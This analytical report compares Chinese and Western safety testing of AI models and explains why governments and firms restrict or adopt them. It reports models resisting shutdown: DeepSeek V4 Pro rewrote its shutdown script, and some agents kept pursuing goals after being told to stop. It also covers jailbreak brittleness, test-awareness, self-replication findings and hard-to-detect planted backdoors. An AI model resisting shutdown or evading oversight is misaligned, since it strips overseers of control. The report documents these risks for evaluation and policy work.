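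The published settings are more useful to an outside critic. CAISI states which version of GLM-5.2 it ran, which agent software it used and how many tokens the model could spend. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings and used a special prompt from Z.ai for the maths problems, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. With settings like these, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the public benchmarks, including the hacking benchmark on which DeepSeek did badly, but they would need CAISI's help to repeat PortBench.

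The cost comparisons are easier to dispute, because they depend on which American model CAISI chooses. In September 2025, it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. That American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026, CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that were significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

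DeepSeek looked far cheaper when UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. Both comparisons are reasonable. CAISI's is more useful to someone looking for the cheapest adequate model, while UK AISI's shows how much less an attacker might now pay for abilities that were recently expensive.

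Neither settles what the ministry would pay. At the prices in CAISI's report, a thousand questions would cost about $4.52 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $2.85 with GPT-5.4 mini, if each question came with 2,000 tokens of benefit rules and got a 300-token answer, with no extra tokens for reasoning. If the provider could reuse stored copies of 1,900 of those 2,000 tokens, the costs would fall to about $1.25 and $1.57, making DeepSeek cheaper. If the ministry ran DeepSeek in its own data centre, it would pay for servers instead of tokens.

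The published findings also don't cover hidden behaviour that someone might have planted in a model, although looking for backdoors is one of CAISI's duties. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The warning is reasonable, but a model from any country could have hidden behaviour. Finding it would take a different kind of test, and a high score for ability or resistance to hijacking is almost no evidence that it's absent.

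## What have Chinese tests of Chinese and foreign models found?

Chinese testers have found many of the same faults as American and British ones, especially safeguards that fail under deliberate attack. Their published comparisons don't favor Chinese companies, and in three of them models from Anthropic or OpenAI were rated safest. But CAICT, the government-backed research body, withholds the names of most of the models it tests, and much Chinese testing checks whether a model follows political rules that many foreigners would call censorship.

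### Political content and severe risks

Chinese tests cover compliance and severe risks. Compliance tests check whether a service open to the public obeys Chinese rules, including rules on political content. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them from generating calls to overthrow the socialist system. Tests for severe risks assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or hack a network, or could escape human control.

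Chinese officials treat political content as a safety matter in its own right. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that the minister of state security had named a threat to the security of the country's political regime as one of six principal risks from AI.

Testers who apply such rules can mark an answer the opposite way from American testers. If a chatbot accurately described the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, a Chinese compliance tester would probably fail it. CAISI, which measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, would object if the chatbot refused to answer. An overall "safety" score that includes political content would therefore be of little use to the labour ministry.

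Compliance also has more legal force behind it, according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan cited in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (Ding, 2026). China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red teaming, and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

In November 2025, CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on domestic laws, policies and values, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. This difference may be narrowing. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

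### CAICT's unnamed models

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications, and included some questions that tested for power-seeking or hostility to humanity. The results published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of models that write code.

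Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, was the most comprehensive overhaul so far, according to Concordia AI. It added deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse, the safety of AI agents, and safety in settings such as energy and finance. But the tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these areas. The first results of the year were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

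The most detailed results come from July 2025, when CAICT tested 15 coding models from three Chinese companies. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with more advanced prompt attacks.

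These ratings are of very little use to a buyer because CAICT didn't say which models were high risk. Nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. If the ministry were considering one of the DeepSeek models, it couldn't tell from the published totals whether both were high risk or neither was.

CAICT also reported that attacks tripled an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output, a 200% increase. This result is similarly hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less than one from 20% to 60%.

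CAICT occasionally names a model it has tested. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 wrote before its answers. A filter that reads only the final answer would miss this content.

CAICT recruits companies through an industry alliance, and anonymity probably helps it do so. In 2026 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so the models in such a programme may be safer than average.

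### Shanghai AI Laboratory's three zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory names the models it tests and sorts their risks into three zones. Green means routine use is acceptable with continued monitoring, yellow means the model needs stronger protections and controlled use, and red means the developer should stop developing or deploying the model.

The laboratory draws the lines between zones by considering where people would use a model, who or what could cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. It starts from outcomes it considers unacceptable, which define the red lines. It then works out concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. These scenarios define the yellow lines, which serve as early warnings.

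The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to 18 models in July 2025. Nine were American, eight Chinese and one French.

| Area of risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
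| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

No model reached the red zone. This offers limited reassurance, because the 18 models tested included several small ones and left out some of the strongest available, such as OpenAI's o3. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory said it couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models and would need more detailed study to say more.

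Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the report's seven areas in version 1.5, published in February 2026. They tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a set of hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed those that needed extended planning. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

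Two other findings matter to anyone who adapts a model. When flawed examples made up just 1–5% of the training data, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. If the labour ministry trained a model on old letters to claimants, it would have good reason to check them first. Liu and colleagues also studied agents that become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection, so the ministry shouldn't rely on a safety instruction in the chatbot's prompt.

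### Do Chinese testers favour Chinese models?

The rankings in ForesightSafety Bench show little sign of favouring Chinese companies, although Beijing-AISI had the opportunity to favour them because it chose the risks, the questions and the models. The benchmark has 94 risk dimensions in 20 groups. Seven groups cover basic safety, such as privacy and hate speech, five cover newer dangers, such as robots and loss of control, and eight cover particular sectors, including government services.

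Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tested 22 models with both ordinary questions and five kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT models matched them or came close, while Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models resisted attacks less consistently. Some Llama models looked safe when asked directly, but jailbreaks raised the attack success rate several-fold or even by orders of magnitude.

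DeepSeek's high ranking is the result that looks most generous to a Chinese company. A few months earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's R1-0528 far easier to jailbreak than American models. The difference may be partly because Beijing-AISI tested the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, and partly because its benchmark is broad, so a model that does well on privacy and hate speech can make up for weaker results elsewhere. Tong and colleagues also reported results unfavorable to the company. They found that V3.2-Speciale, a version that DeepSeek had tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures.

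A high rank also doesn't mean a model is safe. Nearly all the models did well on basic safety and in the sector tests, but much worse in tests of agents, scientific misuse, robots, manipulation and existential risk. In agent tasks, some models kept pursuing their goals when people told them to stop.

An American model also came first in a second ranking. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Fudan University in Shanghai, covered seven models, including two that generate images. It combined standard benchmarks, deliberate attacks, tests in several languages and tests of compliance with regulations. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, while the others did well in some kinds of test and badly in others. Every model did much worse under attack. The study didn't include a Claude model, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 or Claude is safer.

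### Concordia AI's risk index

The third comparison comes from Concordia AI, whose Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, the platform scores a model's ability and its safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. The index rises as a model becomes more able to do harm and falls as it gets better at refusing or behaving honestly.

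A simplified formula, which is not Concordia AI's own, shows how such an index behaves:

risk = ability × (100 − safety) / 100

A strong model with an ability of 80 and a safety score of 90 would have a risk of 8. A weaker model with an ability of 40 and a safety score of 50 would have a risk of 20, making it the more dangerous of the two. Small changes in safety also have large effects on risk near the top of the safety scale. If the strong model's safety score fell from 90 to 70, its risk would triple to 24 with no change in its ability.

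In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest risk index had risen over the previous year in all four areas: by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemistry. Trends differed between model families.

| Model family | Home country | Risk index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | United States | Low and steady in all four areas |
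| Grok | United States | Sharp rise in loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax | China | Rose, then fell, in hacking, biology and chemistry |
| Hunyuan | China | Steep rise in biology |

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 in a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak. But the risk index later fell for three Chinese families, which suggests that their developers had started to fix some problems.

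Results from 2026 are more worrying. By the first quarter, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

That may not be directly comparable with the increases of 17–50% in 2025. A new version of a platform may use new tests or calculate the index differently, and either change could raise the numbers. A buyer also can't tell from a rise across the field whether the GPT and Claude families have kept their lead. The 2025 table records how those developers' older models behaved, so the ministry shouldn't use it to choose between models released a year later.

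### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without filters

In November 2026, Concordia AI published a much closer study of one model, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two organizations agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the results.

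The testers compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas they studied. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it scored above human baselines on some benchmarks and might help people solve problems in laboratory work.

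The model's safeguards were much better than in April but still weak against attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to its answers. These attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters, which check the model's inputs and outputs, restored between 18 and 47 points. With these filters, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

If the labour ministry downloaded the weights, it would get this protection only by adding filters of its own.

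In relevant cases, the model rewrote the script that would have shut it down 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real, but the published rates can't show whether it would have rewritten the script more or less often.

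### Where Chinese and Western results agree

Testers agree most clearly about jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research group FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle in several high-risk areas when tested in May 2026. Concordia AI reached much the same conclusion about the later version, even though DeepSeek paid for the evaluation. Concordia AI also found that the model trailed the leading models in dangerous abilities, which fits the eight-month overall lag that NIST reported for the April version.

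Both sides also find that models know a lot of biology. Concordia AI's 2025 report found that four models were better than human experts at spotting faults in laboratory procedures. UK AISI reports that models now outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing procedures.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and UK AISI measured hacking ability in different ways, so their results conflict less than they appear to. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory checked models against specific threat scenarios and put them all in the green zone. UK AISI compared models with people, and says that in 2025 models began to complete tasks that usually require ten years of experience. A model can manage some expert tasks and still be unable to carry out the attack in a threat scenario. The green rating also predates the large jumps in hacking ability in 2026.

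UK AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also differ in emphasis on self-replication. UK AISI found in late 2025 that the best models were fairly good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. Shanghai AI Laboratory had already given some reasoning models a yellow rating. That rating is only an early warning, so the two findings are compatible.

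The risk categories are harder to match. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 divides risks into those that arise within the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider knock-on effects. Several leading AI companies instead set thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a test found that a model gives expert help with a virus, the result would clearly fit a company's framework, but an assessor using the Chinese one could reasonably file it under either the technology or its use.

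Chinese testers also disagree with each other about extreme risks. In its 2025 report, CAICT rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely soon. The report didn't discuss biological or nuclear weapons. Beijing-AISI puts catastrophic and existential risks in a separate group.

### State and industry ties

CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, has the closest ties to the state. One of its 2025 reports had authors from that ministry, the public security ministry and the industry alliance, according to Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Testing organizations also help to write the standards. In March 2026, China's main standards body for AI safety set up a working group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs include one from CAICT and one from a public security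 research institute. Testers who help to write a standard know it well, but they have less reason to report that it measures the wrong thing.

Ding has also criticised Chinese testers for updating their benchmarks irregularly. Of three Chinese benchmarks he checked in the summer of 2025, only CAICT's was still getting regular updates. He had also thought that its scope was shrinking, but later wrote that he had overlooked the detailed tests of coding models, which shows that even a specialist who reads Chinese can miss results when testers scatter them across long reports.

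The work still deserves attention. Testers who wanted only to protect Chinese companies would be unlikely to publish that most of the coding models they tested were medium or high risk, or that a client's model had tampered with its own shutdown. Foreign institutions also take some of these testers seriously. The European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of outside evaluators. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Zhou and Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, on the steering committee with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They serve as individuals, and a committee seat is weaker evidence of good testing than a result that others can repeat.

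Some of the results can be checked in that way. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's free software, for some of its tests, and Beijing-AISI has released ForesightSafety Bench publicly. The labour ministry's engineers could take the benchmark's questions on government services, remove any that don't fit their country, and test both candidate models on the rest. They can't test CAICT's two high-risk coding models, because they don't know which models to download.

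## Why do governments, firms and the public accept or refuse foreign models?

Governments that restrict foreign AI models mostly cite where users' data go and what the developer's government could demand. Testing the model can't settle either point. Firms seem to care more about price and control, and developers around the world have built products on Chinese models. In polls, people trust their own country's models most, but many use models they say they distrust.

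### What a test can settle

A buyer might distrust a foreign model for at least six reasons. How serious each one is depends on whether the developer hosts the model or the buyer downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers.

| Reason for distrust | Can a test of the model settle it? | Developer hosts the model | Buyer runs the weights itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored abroad | No | Users' questions go to the developer | Data can stay with the buyer |
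| Developer's legal duties to its state | No | The state may demand data or changes | The state can't get data the developer doesn't have |
| Hidden behaviour | A test may find it but can't rule it out | The developer could add it at any time | The weights could contain it, but they don't change |
| Censorship | Mostly, for the languages and subjects tested | The developer can change it without notice | Retraining may reduce it |
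| Weak safeguards | Mostly, for known kinds of attack | The developer may run extra filters | The buyer has to add filters |
| Loss of access | No | The developer or its government can cut off the service | The buyer keeps its copy but may get no updates |

The labour ministry could keep claimants' data away from China by downloading the Chinese model it is considering and running it on its own computers. The model's weights can't send data anywhere by themselves, but the software around them can, especially if the model is an agent with internet access. The ministry's engineers would therefore need to block outgoing connections. The ministry could also rent the model from, say, an American cloud company, which would then receive the data instead of the Chinese developer.

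The legal concern is what the developer's home country can require it to do. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". This is a good reason not to send sensitive data to a Chinese company. The law matters less when a ministry runs a copy of the model on its own server, although the Chinese state could still press the developer to alter a later version.

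American law raises a similar problem for users outside the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data even if it stores the data in another country. A ministry that rejected the Chinese service on legal grounds would have to consider the same risk with the American one.

Censorship is easier to test, but the results depend on what testers look for. The American centre found little censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking's English answers. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with Swedish government funding, looked for subtler "guidance", meaning answers that steer the reader towards official views without refusing the question. It tested models from ten companies, including products built on Chinese models, and found some guidance in all of them. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models even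 gave guided answers in English that they didn't give in Chinese.

Developers who tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's models often removed the refusals but left the guidance. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how often an ordinary user would get such answers. Users of a benefits chatbot would probably get them rarely.

### The restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first restrictions followed within days.

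| Place and date | Restriction | Main stated ground | Technical test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it stored them | None published |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Ban on use by government agencies | Data leaving Taiwan | None published |
| Australia, February 2025 | Ban on government systems and devices | Data collection and exposure to a foreign government's orders | A risk analysis, but no published model test |
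| Virginia, February 2025 | Ban on state devices and networks | Security and privacy, including Chinese government access to data | Cited outside studies |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Suspension of new app downloads | Sharing of users' data and gaps in the privacy policy | The regulator examined the app's data flows |
| Germany, June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Unlawful transfer of data to China | None published |
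| United States, July 2026 | Order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | Data transfer to China and possible malware | None published with the order |

South Korea's suspension was the shortest. In April 2025 the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they had typed, abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed that month. The other restrictions don't appear to have been lifted, but there has been little public reporting on most of them since 2025.

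Virginia's order relied most openly on technical evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the order mentioned studies that had found unencrypted data transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaks and a failure to block harmful prompts. Unencrypted transmission is a strong reason to keep the app off civil servants' phones. The other two findings are weaker reasons, because civil servants using the model for routine work are unlikely to jailbreak it.

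The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) covers DeepSeek's own applications, but it doesn't clearly cover an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. In early 2025, lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed broader bills that would ban DeepSeek and other Chinese models from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

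The American federal order goes much further than Virginia's. The Department of Homeland Security issued it on 24 July 2026 and published it in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems.

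*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the department's two main reasons from the notice. The first is that "DeepSeek-hosted instances" collect personal information and may send sensitive data to China. The second is that the models themselves could contain malware or other security flaws.

The first ground doesn't apply to a copy of DeepSeek that runs on an American agency's own servers. The ban on such copies therefore rests mostly on the second ground, for which the department published much less evidence. The notice says that the models "may contain malware" but doesn't report that anyone had found any.

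*US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, quotes the department as citing "multiple threat vectors". Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) cites a BBC report that the department had not specified the threats.

"Malware" here could mean ordinary malicious code or behaviour that a developer has trained into the weights. Files in some older formats for weights can run malicious code when a user opens them. Security software can scan for this code, and newer formats avoid the problem by storing only numbers. Trained behaviour is much harder to find because it looks like any other part of the model.

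The American centre published its tests of DeepSeek ten months before the department issued the order. The centre found serious weaknesses, but it didn't examine where the app sends data, and its published results don't cover planted behaviour. Its findings could support a warning about DeepSeek's agents more easily than a ban on every product built with DeepSeek's models.

Agencies may also struggle to find everything the order covers. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that products built on DeepSeek are hard to track, and that the order does not cover private use. Colville and colleagues explain that the licences of many Chinese open-weight models let a company build on them without naming them. A contractor could buy a writing assistant from an American firm and never learn which model it uses.

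Diplomacy and commerce also influence these decisions. In June 2026, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reported that Washington had delayed the blacklisting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A month later, after the release of Kimi K3, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Safety tests do not assess whether a company copied its rivals, so they could not resolve that allegation.

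### China's limits and dependence on America

China's commerce ministry called the American ban discriminatory and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

China's own rules restrict foreign models at least as tightly. Developers must register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before launch, as Remler describes. The 2023 measures on generative AI also let regulators block services from abroad that break Chinese rules, including rules on political content. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

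Some of the arguments made in Beijing resemble those made in Washington. In 2023, Chinese military commentators warned that Western models learn from data full of Western political values and could subtly influence their users. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports that Chinese people can still reach foreign models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and that this is common among highly educated users.

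Other countries also have reason to worry about depending on American models. The interruption to British testing in September 2026 showed that American companies may follow a White House request even when it disrupts an established arrangement with a close ally. If a similar request covered ordinary use, the labour ministry's claimants could suddenly lose access to the chatbot.

Language is another concern. Singapore's digital minister has said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours, according to Colville and colleagues. Open-weight models are attractive because a local team can train them further in its own language. Until American companies release better open-weight models, these teams will often start from a Chinese one.

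### Who uses Chinese models, and why

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly among developers. In the first half of 2025, 39% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, were based on Qwen. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Total downloads of Qwen models overtook those of Meta's Llama models around August or September 2025.

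Success varies widely between Chinese models, though. According to CAISI, a month after release Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. Developers were evidently willing to use an American open-weight model when a good one was available.

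Downloads are only a rough measure of use. One company may download the same model a thousand times because its servers fetch a new copy whenever they restart, while another downloads it once and serves a million customers. Download counts also exclude people who use a model through an app or a cloud service.

Good figures for 2026 on how many businesses use Chinese models in the United States, Europe and the global South are hard to find. The evidence for each region is patchy:

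- **United States.** Colville and colleagues report that a growing number of Silicon Valley companies build products on models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, but they don't estimate the share.
- **Europe.** In a survey by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early 2025, 87% of 292 AI users said they would be willing to use Chinese models. The respondents included AI companies and developers, so they were probably more open to new models than a typical business. Willingness is also a long way from use.
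- **Global South.** Organisations in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have adapted Chinese models. In some of these cases, the adapters themselves censored material on human rights or promoted a narrower idea of those rights.

The last example complicates the usual worry about Chinese censorship, because a government that wants a censored chatbot can start with any country's model if it can download and retrain the weights.

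Price is probably the main attraction for firms. The technology analyst Alvin Graylin told DW that, for 98% of customers, a difference of 1 or 2% "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". His figures are more a sales argument than a measurement, and the government tests found larger gaps on difficult tasks. But many firms want a model to sort emails or summarise complaints, which one that is six months behind can do well.

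Control also affects which models firms accept. A firm that runs its own copy of a model depends much less on the supplier, so it could choose a Chinese open-weight model partly because it doesn't trust foreign suppliers.

### Does national origin change what people trust?

People trust their own country's models most, according to a 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that respondents in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. Yet after their own country's models, people trusted Japanese ones most, with American ones just behind, while Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

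Japan's first place suggests that many people were judging the country rather than its models, since few outside Japan are likely to have used one. Stated distrust also had a limited effect on behaviour. Among non-Americans, 19% said they didn't trust American models, but most people who distrusted those models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

An experiment can separate a model's origin from its quality, which polls can't do. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds. The researchers told some participants that an American company had made it and others that a Chinese company had. Everyone talked to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their stated beliefs.

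Before the debate, participants rated the chatbot labelled "Chinese" lower than the one labelled "American" on human-like trust, which covers good intentions and integrity. The difference was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person shown the American label would have the higher trust score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The label had no measurable effect on whether people expected the chatbot to be competent.

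It didn't protect people from persuasion either. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the two groups moved by similar amounts. The study was large enough that a difference between the groups of more than about 0.28 standard deviations is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The evidence was also weaker for the political topic, government surveillance, than for the other, whether social media makes people stupid.

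The participants had no reason to give either chatbot private information or rely on it for anything important. Both brands were also fictional, so participants had never seen news stories about them. The real DeepSeek might get a stronger reaction.

Huang and colleagues surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. On a five-point scale, respondents rated DeepSeek slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 to 3.50, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations). The gap was wider for emotional trust, such as willingness to share personal concerns (3.44 to 3.18, or 0.38 standard deviations). That gap depended heavily on how much people trusted their government on AI.

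| Trust in government | Type of trust in the model | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Competence | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Low | Emotional | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | Competence | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| High | Emotional | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with little trust in the government rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT almost equally. The survey can't show that national origin caused the differences, because the models also differ in how they write Chinese and how easy they are to access from China. Many respondents were students, and the survey dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek was at the height of its fame.

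Some of this trust has a practical basis. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports that one office worker in Shanghai preferred her data to stay in China because, as a citizen, she could seek protection there if something went wrong. People in other countries could reasonably want their data kept within reach of their own courts for the same reason.

A third study, *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026), separates origin from performance, as the American experiment does. It attributes an identical model to the home country, a rival power or an international open-source community. According to the abstract, which gives no sample size or effect sizes, origin affected people's judgements.

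None of these studies gave people a certificate or a test result, so they can't show whether either would increase public trust, as some governments hope. An experiment could find out by telling half of each group that an independent institute had tested the model and found no serious faults. It could also vary the institute's nationality, since an American certificate might reassure users in Canada more than users in China.

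### Should a model be judged by its origin?

The argument for judging a model by its origin starts from the limits of testing. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who tried a million of them at random would have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. Researchers can also search the weights for signs of planted behaviour, but no known method can reliably rule it out.

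If tests can't show whether someone has tampered with a model, a buyer has to consider who had the opportunity and a motive to do so. Remler argues that the most serious risks of Chinese AI come from China's political system, in which a company has no real way to refuse the Communist Party. On this view, a clean test result from a Chinese model should reassure an American agency less than the same result from an American model.

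Even so, Remler doesn't want origin to replace testing. The report recommends publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and setting up a classified testing programme. This makes sense because even a buyer who refuses every Chinese model needs to know what an attacker could do with one.

The same argument applies to domestic models, because no test can rule out hidden behaviour in an American model either. An employee could plant it, or an outsider could slip poisoned text into the public web pages that developers use for training. The risk may still be greater with a model from a rival country, because a rival government may have much more reason to plant something than a domestic company does.

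On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic, an American developer, as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any such limits. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

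The designation affects other companies. Before the ruling, JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised federal contractors to list where they used Anthropic's technology and plan how to replace it. Agencies now face a similar task with DeepSeek.

The case isn't over. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The ruling is not evidence that Anthropic has sabotaged a model or would do so. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

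Still, the majority's reasoning applies to any developer that can change or withdraw a model after a customer depends on it, including every company with a closed, hosted model, wherever it is based. The reasoning applies much less to a downloaded model, because the developer can't change or withdraw the customer's copy. By this standard, a Chinese model running in the Pentagon's own data centre would be safer than Claude, even though the Pentagon would have good reasons to worry about what was already in the model's weights.

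A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' survey answers with those of American and Chinese participants, and found that American values persist in Chinese models. This is compatible with the official guidance that Colville and colleagues found, because a model could give typically American answers about family or religion and still follow the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

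Origin is a good reason to refuse a hosted service for sensitive data, because the developer's legal duties apply directly to whatever it stores. It is a weaker reason to refuse a downloaded model for every purpose. In that case, how much damage hidden behaviour could do matters more. The labour ministry could let a Chinese model explain benefit rules on a server with no outside connections and no access to payment records. If the model had a hidden fault, it might give some claimants bad advice, which staff could notice and correct. Letting the same model write the code for the ministry's payment system would be much riskier.

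## Could one country rely on another country's tests?

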